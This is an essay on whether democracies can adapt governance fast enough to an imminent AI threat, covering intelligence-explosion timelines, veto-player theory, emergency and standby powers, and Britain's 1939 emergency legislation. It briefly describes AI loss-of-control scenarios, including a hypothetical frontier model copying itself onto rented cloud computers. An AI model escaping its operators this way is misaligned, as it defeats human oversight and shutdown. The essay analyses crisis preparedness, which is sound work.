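# Can democracies change their governance fast enough to meet an imminent technological threat?

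## What rapid governance change means, and why AI raises the question

Governance is the laws, institutions and international rules that a society uses to control what people, companies and governments do. In a democracy it usually changes slowly, because ministries consult, legislatures debate and amend, and courts hear challenges. A major statute can take years to go from proposal to enforcement. Rapid governance change means doing that work in weeks or months, while a threat is still developing. It can involve sweeping new laws, state control of an industry, or new international rules. Democracies have done parts of this in wars, pandemics and financial crises.

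People who study advanced AI disagree about whether democracies could do the same for a dangerous technology before it causes damage. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, doubts that today's democracies could. He told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that the US Congress is gridlocked and that the European Union is serious but slow, with consultations that run for months or years. He thinks technological progress may eventually run ten times faster than it has historically, with political crises speeding up to match. Taking a day to make a decision would then be like taking ten days now.

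By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would neglect AI until the threat was close and then move all at once (*Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project*). He compares this to the response to Covid. Around the start of March 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The environmentalist Lester Brown had earlier made a similar argument about climate policy, citing the American switch to war production within months as proof that a country can restructure its economy quickly once convinced of the need. Others point to Britain in 1939. Google's chief executive has argued that humanity becomes more likely to rally as the risk from AI rises. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds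 It, Everyone Dies* answers, in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, that nearly everyone in power assumes somebody else will solve the problem.

Both camps can accept that democracies sometimes move very suddenly, but they differ over whether the sudden movement would come in time. Aschenbrenner himself calls the Covid response "late, crude, blunt", and his account of the atomic bomb is mostly about delay. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. The full-scale American effort began in December 1941, more than two years after the letter.

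### How AI could shorten the lead time

A government responds to a threat in time if its response time fits within the lead time. Lead time runs from the first usable warning of the threat to the point after which action comes too late. Response time is how long the government takes to recognise the threat, authorise action and carry it out, plus any time needed to bring in other states. The same government can therefore be fast enough for one threat and far too slow for another.

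*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) describes how AI could shrink lead time. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The argument starts from the growing share of AI research that AI systems already do. Anthropic reports that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only high-level human supervision, and that by August the share was 26%. If AI comes to do nearly all AI research, a loop can form in which better systems do more and better research, which produces still better systems. Each round can start without building a factory, because the gains come from software. In the strong version of this loop, called an "intelligence explosion", years of advances are compressed into months or less.

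Whether the loop accelerates or peters out depends largely on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labour. The model assumes that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how steeply the returns diminish. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate climbs over time only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Historical data on three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On the averaged figures (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its present pace after roughly 17 months.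 A year's worth of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

At that pace, a bill that needs a year to pass would take effect after a decade's worth of further progress. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warns that AI-accelerated progress could make a governance framework obsolete within months of its introduction.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is uncertain. Two of the three 90% credible intervals for r include values below 1, at which the loop dies out. Computing power was also growing fast in the years the data cover, which may inflate r, although most estimates also leave out some kinds of improvement that would raise it. The 17-month figure does not account for any shortage of computing power for experiments, and a single training run can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains have not yet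 reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

Even without a full explosion, automation could shorten lead time by making the warning come later and the deadline earlier. People can see a data centre being built and object to it, as Davidson points out, but a company can improve its algorithms without outsiders knowing, and companies use their newest systems internally first. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI at all. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and no state can easily prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. On this view, governments could lose the ability to restrain AI once a dangerous model is trained, well before it does any harm, and they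 might not realise it at the time.

A faster world would cause less trouble if everything sped up equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, illustrates this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, but people still think, sleep and argue at the old speed. How much this matters varies by field. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues note, attack and defence might both run at the speed of AI systems. A virus, by contrast, spreads by itself, while vaccinating people against it requires factories and nurses.

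They therefore ask governments to shorten their response times. Their suggestions include bringing AI systems safely into policy work and keeping emergency plans for several scenarios, including loss of control, in which operators cannot reliably stop an AI system from acting against their intentions. They expect ordinary policymaking to fall behind, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They also want safeguards against abuse, because a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

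### The four stages of response time

Response time has four stages: recognition, authorisation, implementation and agreement with other states. A scenario in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows why they need separating. An unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. For recognition, somebody has to detect this and persuade the government that it is serious. For authorisation, an agency has to be responsible for the problem and have the legal power to order a shutdown. For implementation, people have to find the copies and stop them. If some of the computers are abroad, another government also has to agree to cooperate.

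Recognition means that the people who can act accept that they need to. Alarm among experts is not enough, as the physicist Leo Szilard found when colleagues mocked his early appeals for secrecy about nuclear research. Official procedure can also hinder recognition. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

Authorisation is the grant of legal and political permission, which a good plan still needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that its authors believe would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they add that the political will to do so does not yet exist.

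Implementation covers everything that happens between signing a measure and its taking effect. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, is often cited as an example of fast implementation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits it with compressing a process of five to ten years into months, and notes that it gave existing agencies new mandates and needed no new legislation. Fast implementation may be harder for AI. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 crisis capabilities and judged that, without specific preparation, governments could not use most of those 13 within the time a scenario allowed. The gap looked widest for loss of control and for seizures of power, but these ratings are a small team's own judgement.

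Agreement with other states matters because a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind rivals. Barnett therefore concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. Davidson proposes having an agreement ready before a crisis, because negotiating one takes so long.

A government can be quick at one stage and slow at the next. The United States took two years to recognise what the atomic bomb meant, then less than four to build one. In 1939 Britain granted itself sweeping powers in a day but left some of them unused for months. Whether a government acts in time depends on whether all the stages together fit within the lead time, so passing a law a day sooner helps little if hiring the inspectors takes a year.

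### Powers for emergencies

Governments can also do some of this work before a threat arrives, and several legal devices exist for the purpose.

Emergency powers give a government wider legal authority than it normally has during a declared or defined crisis. During the Covid public health emergency, for instance, US health officials could waive some of the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

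An enabling act is a statute that lets the executive make rules with the force of law. Most are routine. Britain's minimum wage, for example, goes up regularly without a new act of Parliament, because a 1998 statute lets ministers set the rate by regulation.

Standby powers are emergency powers that a legislature enacts before a crisis and a government can use only once a stated condition is met. Ministers in England, for example, can restrict water use by drought order under a law that goes unused in wet years. A proposal summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon would give the British government similar powers to direct AI companies and restrict access to models during a crisis.

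The trigger is the condition that must be met before standby powers can be used. For a drought order it is, roughly, an exceptional shortage of rain that threatens a serious shortage of water. Triggers for AI are harder to write. Several developers have published "if-then commitments" to take specified safety measures if a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, but their thresholds differ and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disagreement can block action altogether.

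A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons", passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

Preparation of this sort may matter more than how vigorously a government acts once a crisis begins. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that crises seldom create new governance mechanisms and more often activate existing ones. Britain's War Book, which set out the steps each department had to take as the country moved to war, is an example. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that the 1939 edition would have been impossible without existing emergency powers and an unbroken line of War Books going back to 1911.

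### Acting fast, acting well and returning to normal

People who argue from wartime or Covid tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether a democracy can act fast, whether it can act well when it acts fast, and whether it can return to normal afterwards.

The response to the 2008 financial crisis shows that a fast decision is not necessarily a good one. The US Treasury and Federal Reserve used extraordinary powers to steady the markets. According to Chatham House, this made rapid decisions possible, but critics objected that it entrenched the position of those already dominant. Governments can also act quickly on the wrong plan. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues note, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

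Some of what slows democracies down also helps them catch mistakes. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow concedes that authoritarian governments can deploy AI faster, but points to Chinese Covid-tracking apps whose false positives trapped people in lockdown with little ability to challenge them. She calls the choice between speed and democracy a false one. This single example is weak support for such a general claim, and her remedies, such as standing expert bodies with delegated authority, would still have to work under the pressure of a real emergency.

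People who want fast action give the least attention to returning to normal afterward. In one mild example, the American Covid emergency was not due to end until May 2023, more than three years after it began (Robertson 2023, *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over*). Davidson worries about the temptation to hand power to one trusted leader who can decide quickly, and a writer in New Humanist fears that dread of AI could lead democracies to suspend freedoms. The temptation appears in a New Republic article, *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, which holds that for AI "it is already 1939" and that in a true emergency a president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied his chief justice in 1861. If such habits persist, the result is democratic backsliding, a decline in the quality of a country's elections, liberties or checks on the executive. AI makes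 the return to normal harder in one respect, because the knowledge of how to build a dangerous model does not go away as a war or an epidemic does, so a government could always find a reason to keep its powers.

### The kinds of evidence

No single body of evidence covers this whole question. Institutional theory explains why some constitutions allow faster decisions than others, but it mostly describes ordinary politics, which stops in an emergency.

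National case histories give the most detail about how rapid change works, but they are skewed towards successes. People cite Warp Speed and the wartime factories because they worked, while the emergency schemes that failed are much less familiar. Any assessment of whether danger produces action has to include the cases where it did not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that very ambitious proposals for international control briefly became politically viable in the early atomic age, but most of them failed. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) holds that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, yet observes that action on climate change remains difficult even though it is a crisis with fairly clear scientific consensus.

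Statistical comparisons between countries can include those failures. But researchers must reduce "speed" and "abuse" to things they can count, and countries with different institutions also differ in wealth, size and much else.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with arms control cases in which treaties came after armies had used the weapons, so governments could learn from that use. An agreement on dangerous AI might have to come before anyone deploys the technology. The paper conjectures that less time is available for such an agreement than those treaties took. It notes that the treaty intervals are observed, but that the time available for AI is a guess.

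Surveys, crisis exercises and scenario studies can deal directly with an imminent AI threat, but the participants know that nothing real is at stake, and the groups are often small. The most direct evidence is what governments have already done about AI, but it covers only a few years, and no government has yet had to act against an AI threat that it accepted as both imminent and catastrophic.

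## Theory: what makes democratic institutions slow or fast

Constitutions differ in how many people or bodies must agree before a policy changes. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls each of them a veto player. A new law in Greece needs only Parliament's agreement. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president. Parties can also be veto players. Each partner in a coalition government can usually block a bill, while a single-party British government is the only veto player in its system. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) argued that policy gets harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their preferences move apart and as each becomes more united internally.

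A policy change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to existing policy. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the set of changes that can pass or leave it the same, but can never enlarge it.

### A worked example, and what a shock does

Suppose a country has to decide how tightly to control a dangerous technology, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (full state control). The numbers here are invented. Existing policy is at 30. The House wants 20, the Senate 45 and the president 70, and each prefers policies closer to its own choice. The House is 10 points away from existing policy, so it will accept only policies between 10 and 30. The Senate will accept 30 to 60, and the president anything from 30 up. Those ranges overlap only at 30, so policy doesn't change, even though two of the three want tighter control.

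Abolishing the Senate would not help, because the House and the president already want to move in opposite directions. Tsebelis calls a player in the Senate's position "absorbed". Counting institutions can therefore mislead. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority adds no obstacle. But when François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, so it had to take the same measures through Parliament as bills.

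Now suppose an alarming incident moves all three players 30 points towards control, to 50, 75 and 100. The House is still the most reluctant, but it is now 20 points above existing policy and will accept anything up to 70. The other two will as well, so any policy between 30 and 70 can now pass, even though all three players still have their vetoes.

A shock has to pass a threshold before it can change policy. A 10-point shock moves the House only to 30, where policy already is, so nothing can pass. Beyond that, each further point of shock lets policy move two points further. A government can therefore look paralysed while warnings accumulate and then change policy a lot at once, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects for AI. But the shock has to alarm the House, the Senate and the president. If the House decides the incident was a hoax, policy stays at 30 even if the other two are alarmed.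 Tsebelis (2000) argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that, in general, large changes become possible when all the veto players are far from existing policy and on the same side of it.

A new voting rule can have a similar effect. For years any member government could block European legislation because the Council of Ministers required unanimity. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. By Tsebelis's account, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

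Who writes the proposal strongly affects which of the newly possible policies a country adopts. If the president drafts an emergency bill and the House can only accept or reject it, the president can ask for almost 70, a level the House barely prefers to doing nothing. Once the fear fades, all three players return to their old preferences. The House and the Senate would now like looser rules, but policy is at the president's favourite point, so the president vetoes any repeal. The same veto power that delayed the emergency measure now keeps it in place. With a sunset clause, policy returns to 30 on the expiry date unless all three agree to renew, and the House will refuse.

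The theory concerns which changes are possible, so it can only partly explain speed. Even a legislature that agrees on everything needs time to draft a competent law. Most of the supporting evidence also comes from ordinary politics. For example, Tsebelis cites a study that found more decisive cuts to business and top-rate income taxes under single-party governments between 1986 and 1990. Whether democracies as a group respond more slowly than autocracies is a separate, statistical question. Changes that are blocked in one institution are also sometimes made through another. Tsebelis attributes the US Supreme Court's large role in ending school segregation partly to the difficulty of getting major decisions through the elected branches.

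### Why democracies may do better than this suggests

Delegation is one reason democratic institutions can act quickly. In the example above, passing an enabling act that lets the president set the rules anywhere between 30 and 70 would take one difficult agreement, but each adjustment after that could take days. Standby powers save time in a similar way. Franklin Roosevelt's proclamation of a "limited national emergency" in September 1939 activated statutory powers over the armed forces that he could not otherwise have used in peacetime (Gerstle and Isaac 2020, *States of Exception in American History*). His "unlimited" emergency of May 1941 gave him no new legal powers, although Gerstle and Isaac think it almost certainly increased his practical control over industry.

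The law professor Adrian Vermeule, in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (2008), disputes the claim by critics of delegation that frightened legislatures give the executive unlimited power. Veto player theory gives some reason to expect conditions on that power, since legislators who distrust each other or the next government want to write limits into the law. Those limits protect against abuse but take time to negotiate.

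The free flow of information could help at an earlier stage by getting bad news to people who can act on it. The economist Amartya Sen argued that functioning democracies with a free press do not suffer famines, partly because newspapers report hunger and governments fear voters. Enow makes a related claim about technology, that Chinese researchers censor themselves to avoid political trouble. She does not show that democracies learn of dangers sooner, and any advantage may be small for frontier AI because a free press cannot report what companies keep secret.

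A measure that takes longer to pass may take less time to carry out if the process wins people's consent. People who accept that a government had the right to decide are more likely to pay a tax, report for service or close their shops without being forced. Consent can also make it easier for a government to raise money. Tsebelis notes that many economists want political systems to be able to commit credibly to leaving the rules alone. A lender has reason to worry about a king who can cancel his debts by decree, and less reason if a parliament of taxpayers and creditors would have to agree. England's government borrowed far more, and eventually at much lower interest rates, after Parliament gained control of its finances in 1688. The vetoes that slow down legislation can therefore help a state pay for an emergency once it has decided to act.

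### Who declares an emergency, and who can end it

Nine in ten countries have constitutions that let the government declare an emergency, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. These provisions speed up authorisation by suspending some of the vetoes. Theorists have argued for a century about whether law can control what a government does once it has declared an emergency.

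Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later served the Nazi regime, thought that no rule could list in advance every danger that might destroy a state, so somebody had to decide that the normal rules no longer applied. He argued in 1922 that whoever makes that decision is the real sovereign, whatever the constitution says. He considered parliaments unfit to make it because they would go on debating while the enemy acted.

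The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar replies, in her chapter of Gerstle and Isaac, that the decision looks sovereign only if one considers just the moment when a leader makes it. Statutes, advisers and official procedures shape the choice beforehand, and courts, inquiries and elections can punish the leader for it afterwards. When the Bush administration tried to hold prisoners at Guantánamo beyond the reach of the law, the Supreme Court ruled that they could challenge their detention. Lazar admits that the help came too late for some of them. Her reply works only while the courts and elections survive, and they soon collapsed in the republic Schmitt was writing about.

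Schmitt had earlier described a more limited kind of dictatorship, based on republican Rome, where the senate and consuls could appoint a dictator to deal with one crisis and then step down within six months. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter defended a modern version in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He thought democracies could concentrate power in a crisis and recover it afterwards if they met certain conditions. For instance, whoever will hold the power must not declare the emergency or decide when it ends, and no emergency measure should be permanent.

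Modern states have trouble meeting those conditions. Rome brought in someone other than the regular officeholders. But the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman points out in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that it would be odd to elect a seasoned leader and then replace him just as a crisis arrives. So the powers go to the sitting president or prime minister, who then has a reason to claim that there is an emergency. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020) notes that the United States had been under at least one state of emergency for forty years.

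Ackerman tries to solve this with a timetable. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two if it is not. A simple majority can then keep the emergency going for two or three months. Extending it for another two months requires 60% of the vote, the two months after that 70%, and any further extension 80%. Opposition parties get a majority on the oversight committees, with full access to documents. In Tsebelis's terms, the scheme begins with very few veto players and adds more as time passes, so ending the emergency gets easier.

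*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2006) objects that Ackerman's account of the problem undermines his solution. If politicians exploit panic to extend their powers, it is hard to see why they would adopt a timetable that takes those powers away. Vermeule and Eric Posner, a fellow law professor, later applied the objection to constitutional theory in general. They imagine a paper that argues that all officials try to maximise their power, then proposes that judges, who are officials, fix the problem. A legislature could avoid this difficulty by adopting the timetable during a calm period. But Ackerman concedes that amending the US Constitution is unrealistic and proposes an ordinary statute instead, which a panicked majority could repeal.

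The timetable has another weakness when applied to dangerous AI. Ackerman designed it to reassure the public after a terrorist attack, and he says such attacks do not threaten the state's existence. The 80% rule would apply after six or seven months, so if the danger from a technology lasted for years, a little over a fifth of the legislature could end the restrictions while the danger was still growing. A government would therefore need to use the first months to pass ordinary legislation.

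Posner and Vermeule think courts and critics should defer to the executive. In Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they argue that judges have too little information and expertise to choose better security policies than the government does. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, they address the two usual objections to deference: that governments never fully give up emergency powers, so these accumulate, and that frightened people support bad policies. On the second objection, they reply that judges are also subject to fear. They also make a good point for anyone worried about slow institutions, that fear can improve decisions by motivating people to overcome inertia.

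Posner and Vermeule struggle to answer the objection that leaders lie. A critic in The American Conservative accuses them of assuming that presidents in an emergency will not deceive the public or go after scapegoats, and cites the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Posner and Vermeule's argument also depends on the executive knowing more than anyone else, which is often true of terrorist plots but less obviously true of frontier AI, where a government may rely on what the companies choose to tell it.

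Oren Gross, another legal scholar, would leave the constitution as it is and let officials act illegally in extreme cases, provided that they openly say what they have done and accept the public's decision to ratify or punish it. Abraham Lincoln's message to Congress of July 1861 comes close to this. He had suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, without clear authority. He explained why and invited Congress to judge, though he maintained that he had broken no law. Gross hopes that officials will hesitate to act illegally because they can't be sure the public will approve, and that nobody will stretch the law to fit the emergency.

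Verdicts after the fact, however, are easy to delay or escape. Lazar's chapter in Gerstle and Isaac describes how a military court in wartime Hawaii sentenced a man named Spurlock to five years' hard labour without trial after a scuffle with a civilian. When he appealed to the Supreme Court, the authorities released him, so the Court no longer had a case to decide. The same happened to several other prisoners. A frightened or grateful public may also forgive too much. Acting illegally can also be slow, since a company may well ignore an unlawful order to shut down its computers.

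Lazar herself argues that all of this starts from a false division between normal and exceptional times. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, she points out that governments limit rights every day to keep order, for example through the criminal courts. Emergencies differ in urgency and scale, which are matters of degree, so leaders should answer to the same standards as ever. She thinks time limits make sense because the longer a threat lasts, the more chance a legislature has had to pass a properly considered law.

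Without a sharp line, however, nobody can say exactly when a leader has crossed it. Lazar grants that politicians can exploit the vagueness of the word "emergency". She answers that no design is completely safe, and that having no emergency powers has proved no safer because states without them improvise. She thinks institutions should favour caution in ambiguous cases. But when a catastrophe is possible, it is unclear which choice is the cautious one, because both a needless crackdown and a missed threat could do great damage.

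### Illustration 1: response time against lead time

Standby powers are often proposed as the way to make a democracy fast. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much they can do. A government has a lead time of 180 days and responds in four consecutive stages. The table shows how many days each stage takes.

| Stage | Ordinary legislation | Standby powers | Standby powers and trained staff |
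|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Authorisation | 120 | 10 | 10 |
| Implementation | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Agreement with other states | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Response time | 330 | 220 | 160 |
| Against a lead time of 180 | 150 late | 40 late | 20 to spare |

Standby powers save 110 days, but the government is still late unless it has also trained the people who will use those powers. Britain's pre-war planners had assumed that officials who had never dealt with the War Book could operate it when the time came. Mason quotes a Home Office civil servant who recorded that this theory "proved to be fallacious".

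Even the trained government has only 20 days to spare. If ministers spend three weeks arguing over whether the trigger has been met, it will miss the deadline. Ministers may also avoid using their emergency powers. British governments have never used those in Part II of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, even for Covid. Mason cites the legal scholar Clive Walker, who thinks politicians dislike admitting a crisis is beyond their control and dislike the Act's parliamentary and judicial checks.

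Standby powers help only if the legislature has passed them by the time the warning comes. Britain's planned Defence Readiness Bill, which is meant to include "powers in reserve", will not reach Parliament before 2027 and could then take years to become law.

A sudden acceleration in AI research might halve the lead time to 90 days. Recognizing the threat and securing foreign agreement alone take 120 days, so the government would miss the deadline even if a domestic statute let ministers act immediately. It would need earlier warning or an agreement that other states had already signed.

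### Illustration 2: false alarms against delay

Acting fast is a mistake if the threat is not real. Suppose early action costs C, the threat would do harm D, and the probability that it is real is p. If early action reliably prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × D > C

With invented values of C = 60, D = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the expected loss from doing nothing is 100. The government should therefore spend the 60, even though nine out of ten such alarms will be false.

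That comparison leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a test will show for certain, in six months, whether the threat is real. If it is, the government will have suffered 100 of harm in the meantime but can still prevent the rest by paying the 60. The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (60 + 100) = 16, far less than 60, so the government should wait. Nine times out of ten, it will learn that it doesn't have to pay at all. This depends on the test being decisive, because waiting six months has no value if it produces only more argument.

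The answer changes again if the harm might become impossible to undo before the result arrives. Let q be the chance that a real threat passes the point of no return during those six months, after which the full harm follows whatever the government does. The expected cost of waiting becomes

p × [q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 160]

With q = 0.8 this comes to about 83, so acting at once for 60 is better. Acting at once remains the better choice as long as q is more than a little over one half. Two people who agree on how likely and how bad the threat is can therefore still disagree about whether to act at once, because only one of them expects a second chance.

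Early action can also do permanent damage. Suppose emergency measures carry a 5% chance of lasting democratic backsliding, a loss the country values at 500. That adds 25 to the expected loss from acting now, bringing it to 85. The expected loss from waiting is just under 84, so waiting is now slightly better. People who fear an irreversible catastrophe and people who fear an irreversible loss of liberty are making the same kind of argument, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to act early.

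Preparation can reduce the expected cost of waiting for the test. Suppose the government spends 5 on standby powers and training, and its faster response cuts q from 0.8 to 0.3. The total expected cost of waiting is then about 48, well below either alternative. This calculation assumes that nobody abuses the standby powers in the meantime and that preparation can still save time, which it could not with the 90-day lead time above.

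Elected politicians may not follow this arithmetic even when it is clear. If they act early and prevent a disaster, voters see what prevention cost but not the disaster it averted. In her chapter in Gerstle and Isaac, Lazar argues that prevention comes more easily to a government like Singapore's than to the American system, where policies with short-term costs and long-term benefits do not help anyone get re-elected. Once an emergency has exposed a lack of foresight, the incentive reverses and leaders overreact to look capable. She gives the example of Chris Christie, then governor of New Jersey, who in 2014 quarantined a nurse returning from treating Ebola patients in West Africa. The quarantine had no scientific justification, and the nurse won in court.

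## Britain from 1939 to 1945: powers granted in a day, used months later

On the evening of 24 August 1939, the British Parliament gave the government power to rule by regulation. Officials had begun preparing for this fifteen years earlier. Ministers did not ask for the power to direct workers, which they needed to mobilise industry fully, until nine months later.

### Preparation, 1911 to 1939

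The War Book dated from 1911. By 1939, according to Mason, each department's manual contained checklists, staffing rosters and step-by-step instructions for jobs such as evacuation and rationing.

In 1914 the law was much less ready than the War Book. Sir Samuel Hoare, Home Secretary in 1939, told MPs that when the First World War began, his predecessor Reginald McKenna had no bill to put before the House of Commons. McKenna brought half a sheet of notes and asked for full powers, and the House took his word for it, according to Hansard (1939), the official record of parliamentary debates. The resulting Defence of the Realm Act had gaps, and the government had to go back to Parliament about half a dozen times. The government had also promised at first to interfere as little as possible with people's work and property. When it later had to interfere a great deal, people sued and often won.

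In *Organisation at the Centre*, a chapter of their official history of the British war economy, Hancock and Gowing (1949) trace the 1939 law back to studies that began in 1924. By July 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers, officers and civil servants planned for war, had approved a draft bill and a draft code of regulations. Hancock and Gowing think the legal preparations were perhaps the most thorough of all the plans for war.

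Drafting a bill costs almost nothing, but aircraft and factories are expensive, and Britain was far slower to prepare them. In 1919 the Cabinet told its planners to assume that there would be no great war for ten years. In 1928 it began moving the starting date forward every year, so the earliest expected war was always ten years away. *Between the Wars*, another chapter of the official history, reports that in 1928 the officers responsible for supplies asked what kind of war they should plan for, but the committee could not tell them even whether the ground would be mountainous or level, or the climate hot or cold.

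The Cabinet dropped the ten-year rule in 1932, but planning became urgent only around 1935. Until early 1939 ministers hoped to fight a war of "limited liability", with a small army. About six months before the war, they raised the army's target to thirty-two divisions. Parliament approved conscription in May, and a Ministry of Supply opened on 1 August.

Some of the other wartime ministries already existed as small planning staffs, or shadow ministries, including one for food that the government set up in 1936. William Beveridge, who was advising on rationing, listed four things it had to have ready: a food controller with full powers from the first day of war, a policy on total supply, a control plan for each essential food, and plans for air attack. During the Munich crisis in September 1938, it had none of them. When war came a year later, it had three well in hand and had printed the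 ration books. If Britain had gone to war over Munich, Parliament could have passed much the same bill, but the government would have had no working plan to control food.

In April 1939 the Cabinet also decided to put the draft law to Parliament at the start of an emergency instead of waiting for war. It would divide the regulations into one set to issue before war broke out and another for afterwards. No statute defined when an emergency began, so the Cabinet would have to judge that for itself.

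### 24 August 1939

On Tuesday 22 August, with German troops moving towards the Polish border, news came from Berlin and Moscow that Germany and the Soviet Union would soon sign a non-aggression pact. The Cabinet decided that day to ask Parliament to pass the bill in a single sitting.

The Commons met at 2.45 p.m. on the Thursday. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, first moved a procedural motion to let the bill go through all its stages that day, and MPs used the debate on it to discuss foreign policy for more than three and a half hours. One opposition member said Chamberlain had the easiest job in the House, because the more he blundered, the more everyone else had to keep quiet and support him. At 6.36 p.m. the House passed the motion by 427 votes to 4.

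MPs never held a recorded vote on the bill itself, though later accounts sometimes treat those figures as the vote on the Act. One of the opponents explained that his group would not force another division because it had already shown its general opposition to the government's policy in the first. The four included George Lansbury, a former leader of the Labour Party.

Hoare opened the debate on the bill at 6.45. The bill would let ministers make whatever regulations they thought necessary for public safety, public order, the defence of the country, the war effort or essential supplies. The regulations could let them detain people without trial, enter any premises, take any property except land, and amend or suspend other Acts of Parliament. In 1914 the government had asked for such powers only after fighting began. Hoare argued that war now moved too quickly for that, mainly because of aircraft.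 He said the "twilight between peace and war" was perhaps the most dangerous period of all, and that he could not say in advance which powers the government would need.

MPs had less than three hours with the bill and used much of that time to ask for limits.

| What MPs wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| A time limit | Yes. The Act would lapse after 12 months unless both Houses renewed it |
| A limit of two months if no war came | No. Hoare thought two months much too short |
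| Approval by both Houses for every regulation within 28 days | No. Parliament could annul a regulation within 28 days, but otherwise it stood |
| A High Court judge, not a minister, to decide on detentions | No. Hoare promised advisory committees |
| No power to amend other Acts | No. The government said regulations would be unworkable without it |
| No use of the powers in labour disputes | Yes. The bill ruled out industrial conscription, and Hoare promised separate laws for labour questions |
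| A ban on press censorship before war, written into the bill | No. Hoare gave his word instead |

Hoare refused to seek Parliament's approval for each regulation, saying there might be hundreds in a year. Parliament therefore had to notice a bad regulation and find time to object, and a member complained that such motions came on at "an impossible hour". Mason counts 377 regulations by the end of the war, or a little over one a week, so Parliament might have coped with approving them. It would have struggled with the far larger number of orders that departments made under them.

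Many of the other limits were only promises. One MP called Hoare's assurances "worthless", arguing that once a department has a power, the minister's character no longer matters. Hoare left the Home Office ten days later.

The bill left the Commons unamended just before half past nine, the Lords agreed to it, and it became law shortly after ten. According to Hancock and Gowing, the planners had marked the detention power for a final check by ministers, but in the haste of that August ministers never found time for it. Few people noticed the omission at the time.

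Parliament could move this fast partly because officials had finished the draft years before. The government had also consulted likely opponents in advance. Hoare added a time limit at the request of opposition leaders. On the Wednesday he had met trade union leaders, who feared that ministers would use the law against strikers. The government also had a secure majority, and MPs could see without expert advice that the German army was dangerous.

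### Nine months of partial mobilisation

The government used some of its new powers immediately. On 1 September Parliament passed another prepared bill in a day, creating the new ministries. Britain declared war on 3 September, and Chamberlain formed a War Cabinet of nine. Parliament passed about sixty more statutes in the opening weeks of the war. Some were needed because the August Act, though broad, did not allow ministers to impose taxes. Others dealt with matters such as military conscription, which ministers could have handled by regulation but thought it wiser to put to a full debate.

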